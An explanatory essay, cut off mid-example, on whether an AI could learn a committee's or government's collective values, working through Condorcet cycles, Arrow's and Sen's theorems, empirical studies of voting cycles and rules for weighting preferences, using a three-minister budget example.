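# Can an AI learn the collective values of a government or committee? Social choice theory and the target of value learning

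## What would it mean for an AI to learn a committee's values?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person or group values from evidence such as choices, statements or feedback, so that an AI can act on those values. It is usually described for a single person. A cabinet, legislature or committee has several members who disagree, so a person or rule has to turn their disagreement into an instruction. Social choice theory, the branch of economics and political theory that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision, dates to the eighteenth century, and several of its best-known results are negative.

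Suppose a committee of three ministers has spare money in next year's budget. They ask an AI to draft a ranking of health, defence and tax cuts by priority. The AI has the minutes of past meetings and the ministers' speeches and voting records, and it can question each minister.

Governments have begun to install systems for roughly this kind of work. In September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor". WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026), which gives the government's own account, describes it as 32 specialised AI advisors that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and make recommendations.

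Even with a single user, it is not obvious what an AI should learn. Inverse reinforcement learning, one family of techniques, infers the goal that would best explain a person's behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that somebody still has to decide whose behaviour to include in the data. He also distinguishes several things that people call "values": a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their choices show), ideal preferences (what they would want if informed and rational), interests, and values proper. An AI could serve one of these well while serving another badly.

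*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) reports that the frameworks, training recipes and benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) are also overwhelmingly built around one user, a set of tools and a shared goal. The paper focuses on outsiders, such as the vendor at the other end of a negotiation, whereas a committee's members disagree with one another.

### Whom the AI works for

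A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts. The AI in the example might work for one minister, for all three ministers as individuals, or for the committee. The last two arrangements involve the same people, but they differ when a minister leaves. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a statement of American law on people who act for others, an individual's death ends the authority of that individual's agent once the agent has notice of it. A body can also be a principal if the law that governs it allows this, and its agent's authority then depends on whether the body still exists and still has its powers. The committee's agent therefore still has a principal if a minister dies or resigns.

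The same law lets two or more people appoint one agent as "coprincipals" in a single matter. If the agent acts for them in a transaction among themselves, it must deal with each in good faith, tell each that it also acts for the others, disclose the facts that would affect their judgment, and otherwise treat them fairly. These duties govern the agent's conduct, so an AI could fulfil all of them without knowing whether to put health above defence.

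In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws two further devices for AI systems from agency law. One is to get the consent of every principal. Kolt thinks this is impractical, if not impossible, for a system with millions of users. It is easy to try with three ministers, but it gives each of them a veto. The other is impartiality, which the law can require of a trustee with several beneficiaries. This would forbid the AI to favour minister 1, but it doesn't settle which ranking would count as impartial. Kolt also cites another legal scholar, Steven Schwarcz, who complains that agency law has focused more on an agent's duty to a given principal than on conflicts among principals.

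The most useful rule for a committee may be that an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal *and from persons whom the principal has designated*. If the committee has resolved that its chair speaks for it on budget matters, the AI at least knows whom to ask. Without such a resolution, an AI that asks for clarification may get different answers from different members.

Serving a committee is also different from serving everyone it governs. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned when its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on other people. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone affected. Suppose all three ministers want a waste incinerator in a district that none of them represents. An AI that gets it built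 there at the lowest price is directly aligned with the committee, but the residents may have good reason to call it socially misaligned. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly treats the choice of principals as a separate source of misalignment. On that view, a system that performs almost perfectly and hides nothing can still pursue one group's goals at the expense of another's.

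The task here is the narrower one of serving the committee, but it differs from direct alignment with a single person. Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps: the principal works out its goals, the principal conveys them to the AI, and the AI turns them into actions. When the principal is a committee, the first step already involves the disagreement that they discuss under social alignment, though among fewer people.

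### What the AI might be looking for

A value learner's target is whatever it is trying to find. There are three possible targets for the committee, and people who talk about "the committee's values" switch between them without saying which they mean.

The AI might look for an attitude that the committee already has, perhaps expressed in a statement it adopted in March that put defence first, or in its founding mandate. Korinek and Balwit ascribe goals to a body whenever that description is useful, and give the example of a government "pursuing the safety and well-being of its citizens". By that standard the committee has goals. But safety and well-being are compatible with any order of health, defence and tax cuts, so ascribing these goals to the committee does not give the AI the ranking it needs. Philosophers who write about *group agents*, bodies whose organisation lets them form and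 act on attitudes of their own, use a stricter standard.

Alternatively, the AI might treat the committee's values as something to compute from its members' views. The list of all members' preference rankings is called a profile, and an aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one collective ranking or choice. Examples include comparing the items two at a time and going with the majority, counting first places, and doing what minister 1 says. A profile can also consist of members' yes-or-no judgments, which a rule can combine in the same way. This approach doesn't assume that the committee has a mind, but it does require someone to choose the rule.

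The remaining candidate for the committee's values is whatever results when the ministers argue the matter through, bargain over it, or take a series of votes. The initial profile need not settle the result, because ministers may change their rankings along the way, which is a large part of why committees hold discussions. If the process has not taken place, the AI has to wait for it or predict it. LaCroix notes that research on *pluralistic alignment*, the attempt to build AI systems that answer to people with differing values, draws on both of the last two ideas, with some of it using social choice theory and some using models of deliberation.

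Any of these targets might turn out to be well defined, and any might not. Three tests decide it:

- *It exists.* There is something for the AI to be right or wrong about.
- *It is unique.* Two incompatible answers cannot both be correct.
- *It does not depend on how the AI asks for it.* The correct answer stays the same when the AI rewords its questions or puts them in another order.

A target can be hard to measure without failing any of the tests. A minister who hides their views in public, keeps no diary and has never voted on a defence bill may still have a definite ranking. The AI will struggle to find it, but more evidence would help. When a target fails one of the tests, more evidence about the ministers does not help, because the problem is in the target rather than in what the AI knows about them.

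A target can also pass all three tests and still not be worth having. "Whatever minister 1 wants" passes them if minister 1 knows what he wants, but few people would accept it as an account of the committee's values.

### The three ministers vote

Now fill in the profile.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Health | Defence | Tax cuts |
| Minister 2 | Defence | Tax cuts | Health |
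| Minister 3 | Tax cuts | Health | Defence |

Each minister's ranking is complete and consistent. We also assume that all three are sincere, that they will not change their minds this week, and that the AI has read the rankings without error, so there are no measurement problems.

The AI then applies majority rule to one pair of items at a time. Ministers 1 and 3 put health above defence, so health beats defence by two votes to one. Ministers 1 and 2 put defence above tax cuts, so defence beats tax cuts by two to one. Ministers 2 and 3 put tax cuts above health, so tax cuts beat health by two to one, even though health beat defence and defence beat tax cuts. This circular pattern is called a majority cycle.

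Whichever item the AI ranks first, there is another item that two of the three ministers prefer. The AI could look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities. But every ranking of the three items contradicts at least one, and the three rankings that contradict only one are the ministers' own, so this method doesn't settle their disagreement. Counting first-place votes also produces a tie, because each item has one.

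The tests help identify what has gone wrong. If the target is a ranking that respects every majority, it fails the first test, because no such ranking exists. If the target is the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities, it fails the test of uniqueness, because three rankings tie. If the target is the winner of a run-off, the result depends on which two options the AI asks the ministers to vote on first, even if no minister's preferences change. When the first vote is between health and defence, health wins but then loses to tax cuts. Starting with defence against tax cuts makes health the final winner, because defence wins the first vote and then loses to health.

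Three ministers can rank three items in 216 different combinations, leaving out ties, and 12 of those (under 6 per cent) produce a cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, Korinek and Balwit overstate the risk for this smallest case when they write that votes among three or more people over three or more options "frequently" end in a cycle. Real ministers' preferences are not random, so the true figure for a given committee could be higher or lower. The hand-picked example does show that a cycle is possible with perfectly sensible members, so an AI that relies on majority voting needs a plan for handling one. Changing the voting rule does not simply remove the difficulty, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for collectively ranking three or more options can meet all of a short list of conditions that look mild.

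Despite this, Korinek and Balwit propose that an AI system could follow a *partial ordering*, respecting the comparisons on which people generally agree and treating the rest as open. To settle more comparisons, they would relax the standard from universal agreement to something slightly weaker, such as near-universal agreement. They also expect smaller groups to agree on more.

The proposal is sensible, but the three ministers are a hard case for it. They aren't unanimous about any of the three pairs, so the partial ordering is empty if it requires unanimity. The only step down from unanimity in a committee of three is two votes out of three, and that standard brings back the whole cycle. The AI can still learn preferences that all three ministers share. If they also had to consider new furniture for the committee room, and all ranked it last, the AI could put it last with complete confidence,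 though the ministers probably wouldn't need an AI to answer that question.

Someone might object that ministers are busy and often badly briefed, so the AI should learn what they would prefer if they understood the issues better, rather than their current rankings. Working out what a person or group would want with more knowledge, thought or discussion is called extrapolation. Nobody holds these preferences yet, so the AI has to infer them rather than read them off present choices. The most ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), which would apply the idea to humanity's wishes as a whole.

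Extrapolation could break the cycle. If minister 3 reads a report on hospital waiting lists and moves health above tax cuts, his ranking becomes health, tax cuts, defence. Health now beats both rivals by two to one, and defence still beats tax cuts, so the committee has a clear majority ranking. But extrapolation could also create a cycle, for example if minister 3 started with this new ranking and a report on the benefits of tax cuts persuaded him to put them first. Better information therefore doesn't guarantee a clear majority ranking.

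An AI learning the values of a single person could face the same problem. Korinek and Balwit observe that people track several kinds of value at once, that these conflict, and that the resulting behaviour may fit no consistent set of preferences. For example, one minister might judge the three items by urgency, cost and popularity. Her ranking by urgency might match minister 1's ranking, her ranking by cost minister 2's, and her ranking by popularity minister 3's. If she compares the items in pairs and prefers whichever ranks higher on at least two of the three criteria, her preferences will form the same cycle as the committee's.

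## Does Arrow's theorem leave a group without a collective preference?

The ministers' cycle arises under one aggregation rule, majority voting on pairs. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and for the next century and a half, people concerned about them mostly examined how particular rules behaved. The economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, instead listed properties that an acceptable rule should have and asked which rules have them.

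### What Arrow proved

The theorem concerns a fixed list of at least three options and a fixed, finite group of people. Each person ranks the options, possibly with ties, and an aggregation rule turns the resulting profile into a collective ranking. In the now standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule returns an answer for every possible profile. Three ministers who may rank three items with ties can produce 2,197 profiles, and the rule has to cope with every one.
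- *Collective ordering.* The answer is always a complete and transitive ranking. It is complete if it places any two options in order or declares them tied. It is transitive if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A ranks at least as high as C. This excludes cycles.
- *Pareto condition.* If every member prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how members rank A and B. If some of them change their minds about C, the order of A and B stays where it was.
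- *No dictator.* No member is such that the group always ranks A above B when that member prefers A to B, whatever the others think.

Any one of these conditions is easy to satisfy if the rule may break another. Majority voting on pairs meets all of them except collective ordering. Always following minister 1's preferences meets all except the ban on dictators. The Borda rule, which scores each option by how often members rank it above the other options, meets all except independence.

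### The proof

The usual proof relies on decisive coalitions. A coalition is *decisive* if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the committee ranks the two in that order, whatever everyone else thinks. The Pareto condition makes the whole committee decisive. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive coalitions until only one person is left.

The proof first shows that a coalition that prevails over everyone else on one pair of options prevails on every pair. Suppose the members of a coalition prefer health to defence, everyone else prefers defence to health, and the group ranks health above defence. Now add tax cuts as a third option. Suppose everyone in the coalition ranks health first, defence second and tax cuts third, while everyone outside it ranks defence first and the other two however they like. The group still ranks health above defence, because nobody's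 ranking of that pair has changed. It ranks defence above tax cuts, because everyone does. By transitivity, it must rank health above tax cuts. By independence, that result depends only on how people rank health against tax cuts, and the outsiders could have ranked those two in any way. So the group ranks health above tax cuts whenever everyone in the coalition does. The same argument with the options in other roles extends this to every pair, which makes the coalition decisive.

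Next, suppose ministers 1 and 2 form a decisive coalition, and the committee holds the rankings that produced the cycle. From best to worst, minister 1 ranks health, defence, tax cuts; minister 2 ranks defence, tax cuts, health; and minister 3 ranks tax cuts, health, defence. Ministers 1 and 2 both prefer defence to tax cuts, so the group does too. We still have to place health in the group's ranking.

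If the group ranks health above tax cuts, it sides with minister 1 alone, because the other two prefer tax cuts. If it does not, tax cuts rank at least as high as health. Defence ranks above tax cuts, so by transitivity it also ranks above health. The group then sides with minister 2 alone, because the other two prefer health to defence. Either way, one minister prevails over both colleagues on one pair. By the earlier argument about spreading power, that minister is decisive on every pair and is therefore a dictator.

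For a larger coalition, divide it into two parts. Give everyone in one part minister 1's ranking, everyone in the other part minister 2's, and any outsiders minister 3's. The same reasoning makes one of the parts decisive by itself. Because the group is finite, repeated division ends with a single person. (In an infinite group it need never end, and the theorem fails.)

The problem arises at the profile from Condorcet's paradox. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) therefore treats Arrow's theorem as a formal generalisation of the paradox, in which any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition, independence and the ban on dictators produces a cycle at some profile.

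### One committee, one profile

Arrow proved that no rule works for every profile. A rule fails his test if it goes wrong on a single profile, even one that no committee will ever hold. The theorem therefore doesn't show that groups have no collective preferences, though people often read it that way. If all three ministers put health first, defence second and tax cuts third, the committee has a collective ranking on any sensible view, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt it. Nor does the theorem show how often cycles occur.

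Arrow required the rule to give an answer at every profile because he imagined someone choosing it before learning what the members want. A company that sells the same AI system to forty cabinets is in that position, but an AI that has already read the three ministers' rankings is dealing with only one profile.

This matters because independence is a condition on pairs of profiles. It restricts how the collective ranking may change when members' rankings change. The economist Ian Little objected to this restriction in 1952, arguing that if tastes change, we may expect a new collective ordering but have no reason to require that it resemble the old one in any particular way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's theorem does not limit someone who only wants a ranking for the actual profile.

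In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, tried to close this gap by proving versions of the theorem for a single profile. They replaced independence with a neutrality condition, which requires a rule to treat two pairs of options the same way if they divide the members the same way. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and each wants more money for himself. Paul favors moving money from Peter to him, and Peter opposes it. They would divide the same way if Paul were the rich one, so a neutral rule must treat the two cases alike. Many people would reject neutrality for that reason.

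The single-profile reply helps a value learner, but less than it seems to. An AI's estimate of the ministers' preferences is never exact, and ministers change their minds. The AI's designers will want to know what happens to the collective ranking if minister 3's second and third choices are swapped, and that question involves two profiles.

### Riker's conclusion and Mackie's reply

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker drew the far more sweeping conclusion that the results of democratic voting are arbitrary and meaningless. Mackie (2009) reconstructs his argument in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* in order to reject it. In Mackie's reconstruction, any rule that relies on pairwise majorities may cycle, and when it does, the outcome can depend on the order of the votes, and so on whoever controls the agenda. Voters can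 also misreport their preferences to gain an advantage, and different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Nobody can therefore work back from a result to what the voters wanted. Riker thought elections were still useful because they let voters remove officials, but he denied that they express a popular will.

If he was right, an AI that reports "the committee wants defence first" is reporting an accident of procedure.

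Mackie answers mostly with evidence. He holds that cycles are absent or trivial among mass voters and that nobody has demonstrated them in real legislatures. He also holds that the commonly used voting rules give different results in contrived examples but tend to agree when applied to real preferences. He points out that although manipulation through misreported preferences might go undetected in any one vote, it doesn't follow that it could go undetected across all votes. He thinks nobody has adequately justified Arrow's independence condition, and he cites experiments in which almost all the subjects rejected it.

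Riker's premises are mostly about what can happen. To conclude "meaningless" from them, he also needs it to happen often, or at least to be undetectable when it does. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often it happens.

### How often majorities cycle

Twelve of the 216 profiles are cyclic because the three rankings in the ministers' cycle can be assigned to them in six ways, and the three rankings that produce the reverse cycle can be assigned in another six. If every ranking is equally likely, the share of cyclic profiles rises towards 8.77 per cent as the number of voters grows. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song 2021) gives this limit, and a limit of 6.25 per cent for a model in which every division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely.

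Neither model describes real people, whose preferences resemble one another. Mackie writes that the slightest departure from equally likely rankings makes cycles rarer as the number of voters grows. This claim is too strong, because if the three rankings in the ministers' cycle were each a little more common than the other three, the majority preferences of a very large electorate would almost certainly form a cycle. We need evidence about real preferences to know whether they make cycles more or less common.

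The evidence strongly suggests that cycles are rare. Song used German surveys from 1977 to 2019 in which people scored politicians from −5 to 5. He converted the scores into rankings, checked every trio of politicians in each survey, and found 206 cycles in 181,579 trios, about one in 900. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, did something similar for 253 national elections in 59 countries. They found no cycle that left the electorate without a winner in the 212 parliamentary elections. They found one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups.

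Those rankings were reconstructed from survey scores, but results from actual ballots are similar. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. They found one in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections in their data.

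Cycles occasionally occur. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle in a poll of Danish voters on their preferred prime minister.

### Why they are rare, and when they might not be

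In 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified a pattern of preferences that prevents cycles. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be placed on a line so that, on either side of each member's favourite, the member likes options less the further away they are. Suppose minister 3 changes his ranking to tax cuts, defence, health. Every minister's ranking now fits a line that runs from health to defence to tax cuts. Defence beats both health and tax cuts, and tax cuts beat health, each by two to one. The majority ranking is therefore defence, tax cuts, health, with no cycle.

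Black proved that this always happens when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, here minister 2. The whole collective ranking also matches minister 2's, but minister 2 isn't a dictator, because under other profiles the committee's ranking would differ from minister 2's. With an even number of voters, ties can spoil the ordering, but a fixed casting vote restores it if that vote follows a ranking that is single-peaked along the same line.

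No arrangement of the three items on a line makes the original profile single-peaked. Someone with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle item last, but minister 1 ranks tax cuts last, minister 2 ranks health last and minister 3 ranks defence last, so none of the three can go in the middle.

Large electorates never satisfy the condition strictly, because their voters hold nearly every possible ranking between them. Barbaro and Kurella argue that it is enough for the condition to hold roughly, with comparatively few people ranking the middle option last. Their closest case was the Dutch election of 2017. Among 938 respondents, one of the three leading parties in the pairwise votes was ahead of another by 8 people, and the centrist party D66 was ahead of one rival by 15. Drawing new samples from the data hardly ever produced a cycle despite these small margins, because about 80 per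 cent of respondents had single-peaked rankings of the three parties and only about 5 per cent held the one ranking that would push both results towards a cycle.

Much of this evidence comes from parties and politicians competing along a left–right line before thousands of voters. A committee of three dividing a budget is a different case, and in online polls, small groups have had a Condorcet winner less often. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and found that only 73.6 per cent had a Condorcet winner. Those polls averaged 33 ballots. Some of the remaining 26.4 per cent must have lacked a winner because of ties, which are common in small groups, rather than cycles, but the data do not show how many. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites figures from Andrew Myers, who runs the service, that 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least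 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, as did 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300.

How often a Condorcet winner exists depends on the subject of the election as well as its size. In the data behind *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86 per cent of all elections had an outright Condorcet winner, but only 37 per cent of those that ranked cities did. There is no obvious single scale on which people judge cities.

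Dividing money is the worst case. Suppose three ministers have 100 million to split and each cares only about their own department. A proposal of 50 for minister 1, 50 for minister 2 and nothing for minister 3 loses to one of 0, 60 and 40, which ministers 2 and 3 both prefer. That loses to 30, 0 and 70, which ministers 1 and 3 prefer, and that loses to the original 50, 50 and 0. Whatever the split, two ministers can do better by cutting out the third. Mackie accepts that pure division of this kind looks unstable in theory, but he adds that some legislatures reach stable divisions by giving nearly everyone a share, perhaps because members care about fairness. If so, their preferences are not the selfish ones in the example.

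The evidence strongly supports Mackie on mass elections. The question remains open for cabinets and small committees, so a designer who relied on the election figures for these groups would be taking a risk.

### Giving up independence

Even a committee whose majority preferences cycle can have a collective ranking if it drops one of Arrow's conditions. Independence is the one usually proposed, because the case for it is weak. Arrow motivated it with the example of a candidate who dies after the polls close. He thought the choice among the survivors should not depend on voters' opinions of the dead candidate. Mackie's counterexample, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the 2000 US presidential election. It seems right that the public's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore should not depend on anyone's opinion of Abraham Lincoln. But independence also excludes voters'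 opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, and those opinions might help show how voters compared Bush and Gore.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on machine learning from preferences, gives a weaker condition that the Borda rule satisfies. This condition allows the group's ranking of A and B to depend on how each member ranks them and how many options each member places between them. That number is a rough sign of how strongly a member prefers one to the other.

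Many rules qualify once independence is dropped, and they can produce different winners from the same ballots. In 2009 Burlington, Vermont, elected Bob Kiss mayor by instant runoff, a method that eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes, round by round. Todd and Volić note that Kurt Wright would have won under ordinary first-past-the-post voting, and that Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, meaning he would have beaten each of the other candidates head to head. These three respectable rules produced different winners even though no cycle blocked a majority winner.

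Disagreement on this scale isn't typical. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, 93.4 per cent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners, which supports Mackie's claim that voting rules converge in practice. When the two rules disagree, the reason is often one that a committee might reasonably argue about. For example, if 60 per cent of voters rank A, B, C and 40 per cent rank B, C, A, the majority winner is A, but the Borda rule picks B, which no voter ranks last.

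The rules agree least when majority voting produces no winner. Todd and Volić took the 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner and compared their own method, which adapts an algorithm for ranking web pages, with three established methods for resolving cycles. Apart from ties, the established methods always agreed with one another. The new method picked the same winner as they did in only six of the 16 elections. In four of the Scottish elections, its winner depended on an internal parameter. Todd and Volić regard the divergence as an advantage because their method uses more of the information in the ballots. Even if they are right, someone would still need to tell an AI which method its committee prefers.

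A rule that violates independence also gives influence to whoever draws up the list of options. Adding a fourth item that nobody expects to fund can reverse the order of two others, so a minister who notices this has a motive to propose such an item.

### Asking less of the collective ranking

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan criticized Arrow's demand for a complete and transitive collective ranking, arguing that it transferred to groups a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later defended transitivity for a different reason, which was that without it the final choice may depend on the order in which the group takes up the options.

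A milder condition requires the group's *strict* preferences to be transitive, but not its ties. A committee could then rank health above defence while counting tax cuts as tied with both. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this condition is compatible with all of Arrow's others. In the same year, Allan Gibbard showed that every rule satisfying them gives special power to a set of members, whom he called oligarchs. The group prefers A to B whenever all the oligarchs do, and never ranks A above B if any oligarch prefers B to A.

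If the three ministers are to be equals, all of them must be oligarchs, and the committee then strictly prefers one item to another only when all three ministers do. This resembles the strictest version of the partial ordering that Korinek and Balwit proposed, except that it treats items the ministers disagree about as tied instead of leaving them unranked. The rule ties all three items in the original profile, and still does after minister 3 changes his ranking, even though there is then a clear majority ranking with defence on top. It avoids contradiction by giving up most of what the AI was supposed to learn. Even weaker requirements, such as only banning cycles of strict preference, allow more rules, but later theorems show that these rules also give some members vetoes once further plausible conditions are added.

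### Letting strength of preference count

Rankings leave out how much people care. Minister 1 may see little difference between defence and tax cuts, while minister 3 would resign over tax cuts. Arrow excluded such information because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's.

One modest addition is to let members grade the options. Each minister calls each item excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the committee ranks items by their middle grade. With an odd number of members, this satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. But the ministers have to mean the same thing by each grade. If their standards may differ without limit, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading.

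The AI can measure preferences more finely by asking about gambles. Suppose minister 2 is indifferent between tax cuts for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of defence, the minister's favourite, and a 10 per cent chance of health, the least favourite. On a scale from 0 for health to 1 for defence, tax cuts then score 0.9. The AI could question all three ministers this way and get the scores below, which fit the original cyclic rankings.

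| | Health | Defence | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minister 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Minister 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Total, counting minister 1 twice | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a weighted total of this kind is the only possibility. Suppose each member's preferences over gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, which is what allows scores like these to represent them. Suppose the group's preferences over gambles obey the same axioms. And suppose the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility *W* for an option *x* must have the form

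*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + *a*₃*u*₃(*x*) + a constant,

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the members' utilities and *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are fixed weights. A stronger Pareto condition makes the weights positive.

Harsanyi assumed rather than proved that the group has coherent preferences, and worked out what form they must take. The economist Peter Diamond challenged that assumption in 1967. A group might not mind which of two members receives something indivisible, yet prefer tossing a coin to giving it to one of them outright, because the coin gives both a chance. The expected-utility axioms forbid that preference.

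The theorem also leaves the weights open, and the choice of weights can determine the ranking. With equal weights, the committee ranks tax cuts first, then defence, then health. Counting minister 1 twice reverses that order. Equal weights aren't neutral, because each minister's scale is arbitrary. If the AI scored minister 1 from 0 to 2 and kept the weights equal, it would get the bottom row of the table. Asking about more gambles won't help, because the answers show how each minister compares the options, not how much one minister has at stake compared with another. Sen proved more generally that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not escape Arrow's result unless those strengths are comparable between people.

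Scoring everyone from 0 to 1 is already a way of comparing them, because it gives a minister who hardly cares about the budget as much weight as one who would resign over it. It also lets irrelevant options affect the result again. If someone adds a fourth item that minister 1 loathes, that minister's scores for the other three bunch together near the top of the scale, and the minister's opinion about them counts for less.

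People routinely compare how strongly others feel; a competent chair, for example, knows which minister is really upset. An AI might pick up the same cues, or look at what each minister gives up elsewhere to win on this issue. But these trades show only how much a minister cares about the issue relative to their other concerns, and a minister with little to trade will look indifferent. Somebody still has to decide how much each minister's concerns should count.

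### A missing target or too many

No ranking respects every majority in the original committee, so one natural target is missing. But the Borda rule, the middle grade, unanimity with vetoes and each choice of weights all give definite results once the ministers have supplied the rankings, grades or scores, even if some results are ties. If the committee told the AI which of these it meant by its values, the AI could be right or wrong about the answer.

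The difficulty is therefore usually that there is more than one possible target. This holds even where majorities don't cycle, as Burlington showed, so the rarity of cycles doesn't fully answer Riker. But his claim that results are meaningless is too strong, since a result has a meaning relative to a rule. He can still claim that the voters' preferences alone don't determine which rule to use. If exactly one rule had met all of Arrow's conditions, an AI's designers could have argued that it was the correct one for any group, but Arrow's theorem shows that none does.

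How much this matters depends on the profile. After minister 3 changes his ranking, pairwise majorities and the Borda rule both put defence first, tax cuts second and health third. An AI could report that order while noting that it ignores how strongly anyone feels. For the original profile, the AI would need other evidence, such as a standing order or resolution in which the committee adopted a rule, because more questions about the three items will not settle which rule to use.

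## Can a group's preference respect each member's own sphere of decision?

Every rule considered so far draws on all the ministers' preferences about every question, but cabinets usually give each minister a department and expect the others to leave some decisions to that minister. Similarly, most people think you should choose the colour of your own wallpaper, even if all your neighbours hate it. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) took up the common objection that majority decision is illiberal and proved that the problem extends to other rules. If a group lets even two of its members each decide something on their own, it cannot always act on the preferences that all its members share.

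### Sen's theorem

Sen keeps two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and the Pareto condition. He adds *minimal liberalism*, which requires that at least two members each be decisive, in either direction, over at least one pair of options. Arrow's dictator has this power over every pair. Sen proved that any rule meeting all three conditions produces a cycle at some profile.

In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel prosecuted as obscene in Britain in 1960. Either a man called Prude reads it, a man called Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more, and he would least like nobody to read it.

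- Lewd prefers reading the book to leaving it unread. That is his own affair, so the group ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
- Prude prefers leaving the book unread to reading it. That is his own affair, so the group ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
- Both prefer that Prude should read it rather than Lewd, so by the Pareto condition the group ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it".

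The three rankings form a cycle.

The same construction works for other pairs of options. Suppose one member is decisive over A and B, and another over C and D. Let the first rank the options D, A, B, C and the second B, C, D, A, and let everyone else prefer D to A and B to C. The group must then rank A above B and C above D, because the two members are decisive over those pairs, and B above C and D above A, because everyone agrees on them. This ranking is a cycle. If the two pairs share one option, a cycle can be built from rankings like those of Lewd and Prude. If both members are decisive over the same pair, a contradiction arises whenever they disagree about it.

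Giving up independence, the most popular way out of Arrow's theorem, does not avoid Sen's contradiction, because Sen's theorem does not assume independence, as *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) notes. Arrow's proof used independence to carry a result from one profile to another, whereas Sen's contradiction arises within a single profile. Minimal liberalism does include a limited form of independence, because the group's ranking of Lewd's pair depends only on how Lewd ranks that pair, but the group's ranking of any other pair may depend on anything.

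The proof also does not need a transitive ranking. It assumes only that strict preferences do not form a cycle, so relaxing the conditions on how a committee treats ties does not avoid the result. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states a version that applies even to a rule that picks a winner without ranking the options. Such a rule cannot pick "Lewd reads it", because both people prefer "Prude reads it". It cannot pick "nobody reads it" without overriding Lewd, or "Prude reads it" without overriding Prude, so it has no option left to pick.

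Comparing how strongly people feel helps less here than with Arrow's theorem, because a decisive member prevails however much the others mind. Sen wrote that such comparisons were "not much of a cure" for this kind of result. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, shows that such comparisons can be a cure if they also limit when people may exercise their rights, for example through a principle of justice that gives priority to the worst off.

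### Two departments and one tool

Suppose a government has one licence for a tool that links citizens' records across public databases. Interior could use it, Health could use it, or nobody could. The Interior minister distrusts the tool and would prefer that nobody used it, but if some department must, she would choose her own because she trusts it to guard the data. The Health minister thinks the tool would do the most good at Interior, but he would rather use it himself than have nobody use it.

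| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior minister | Nobody | Interior only | Health only |
| Health minister | Interior only | Health only | Nobody |

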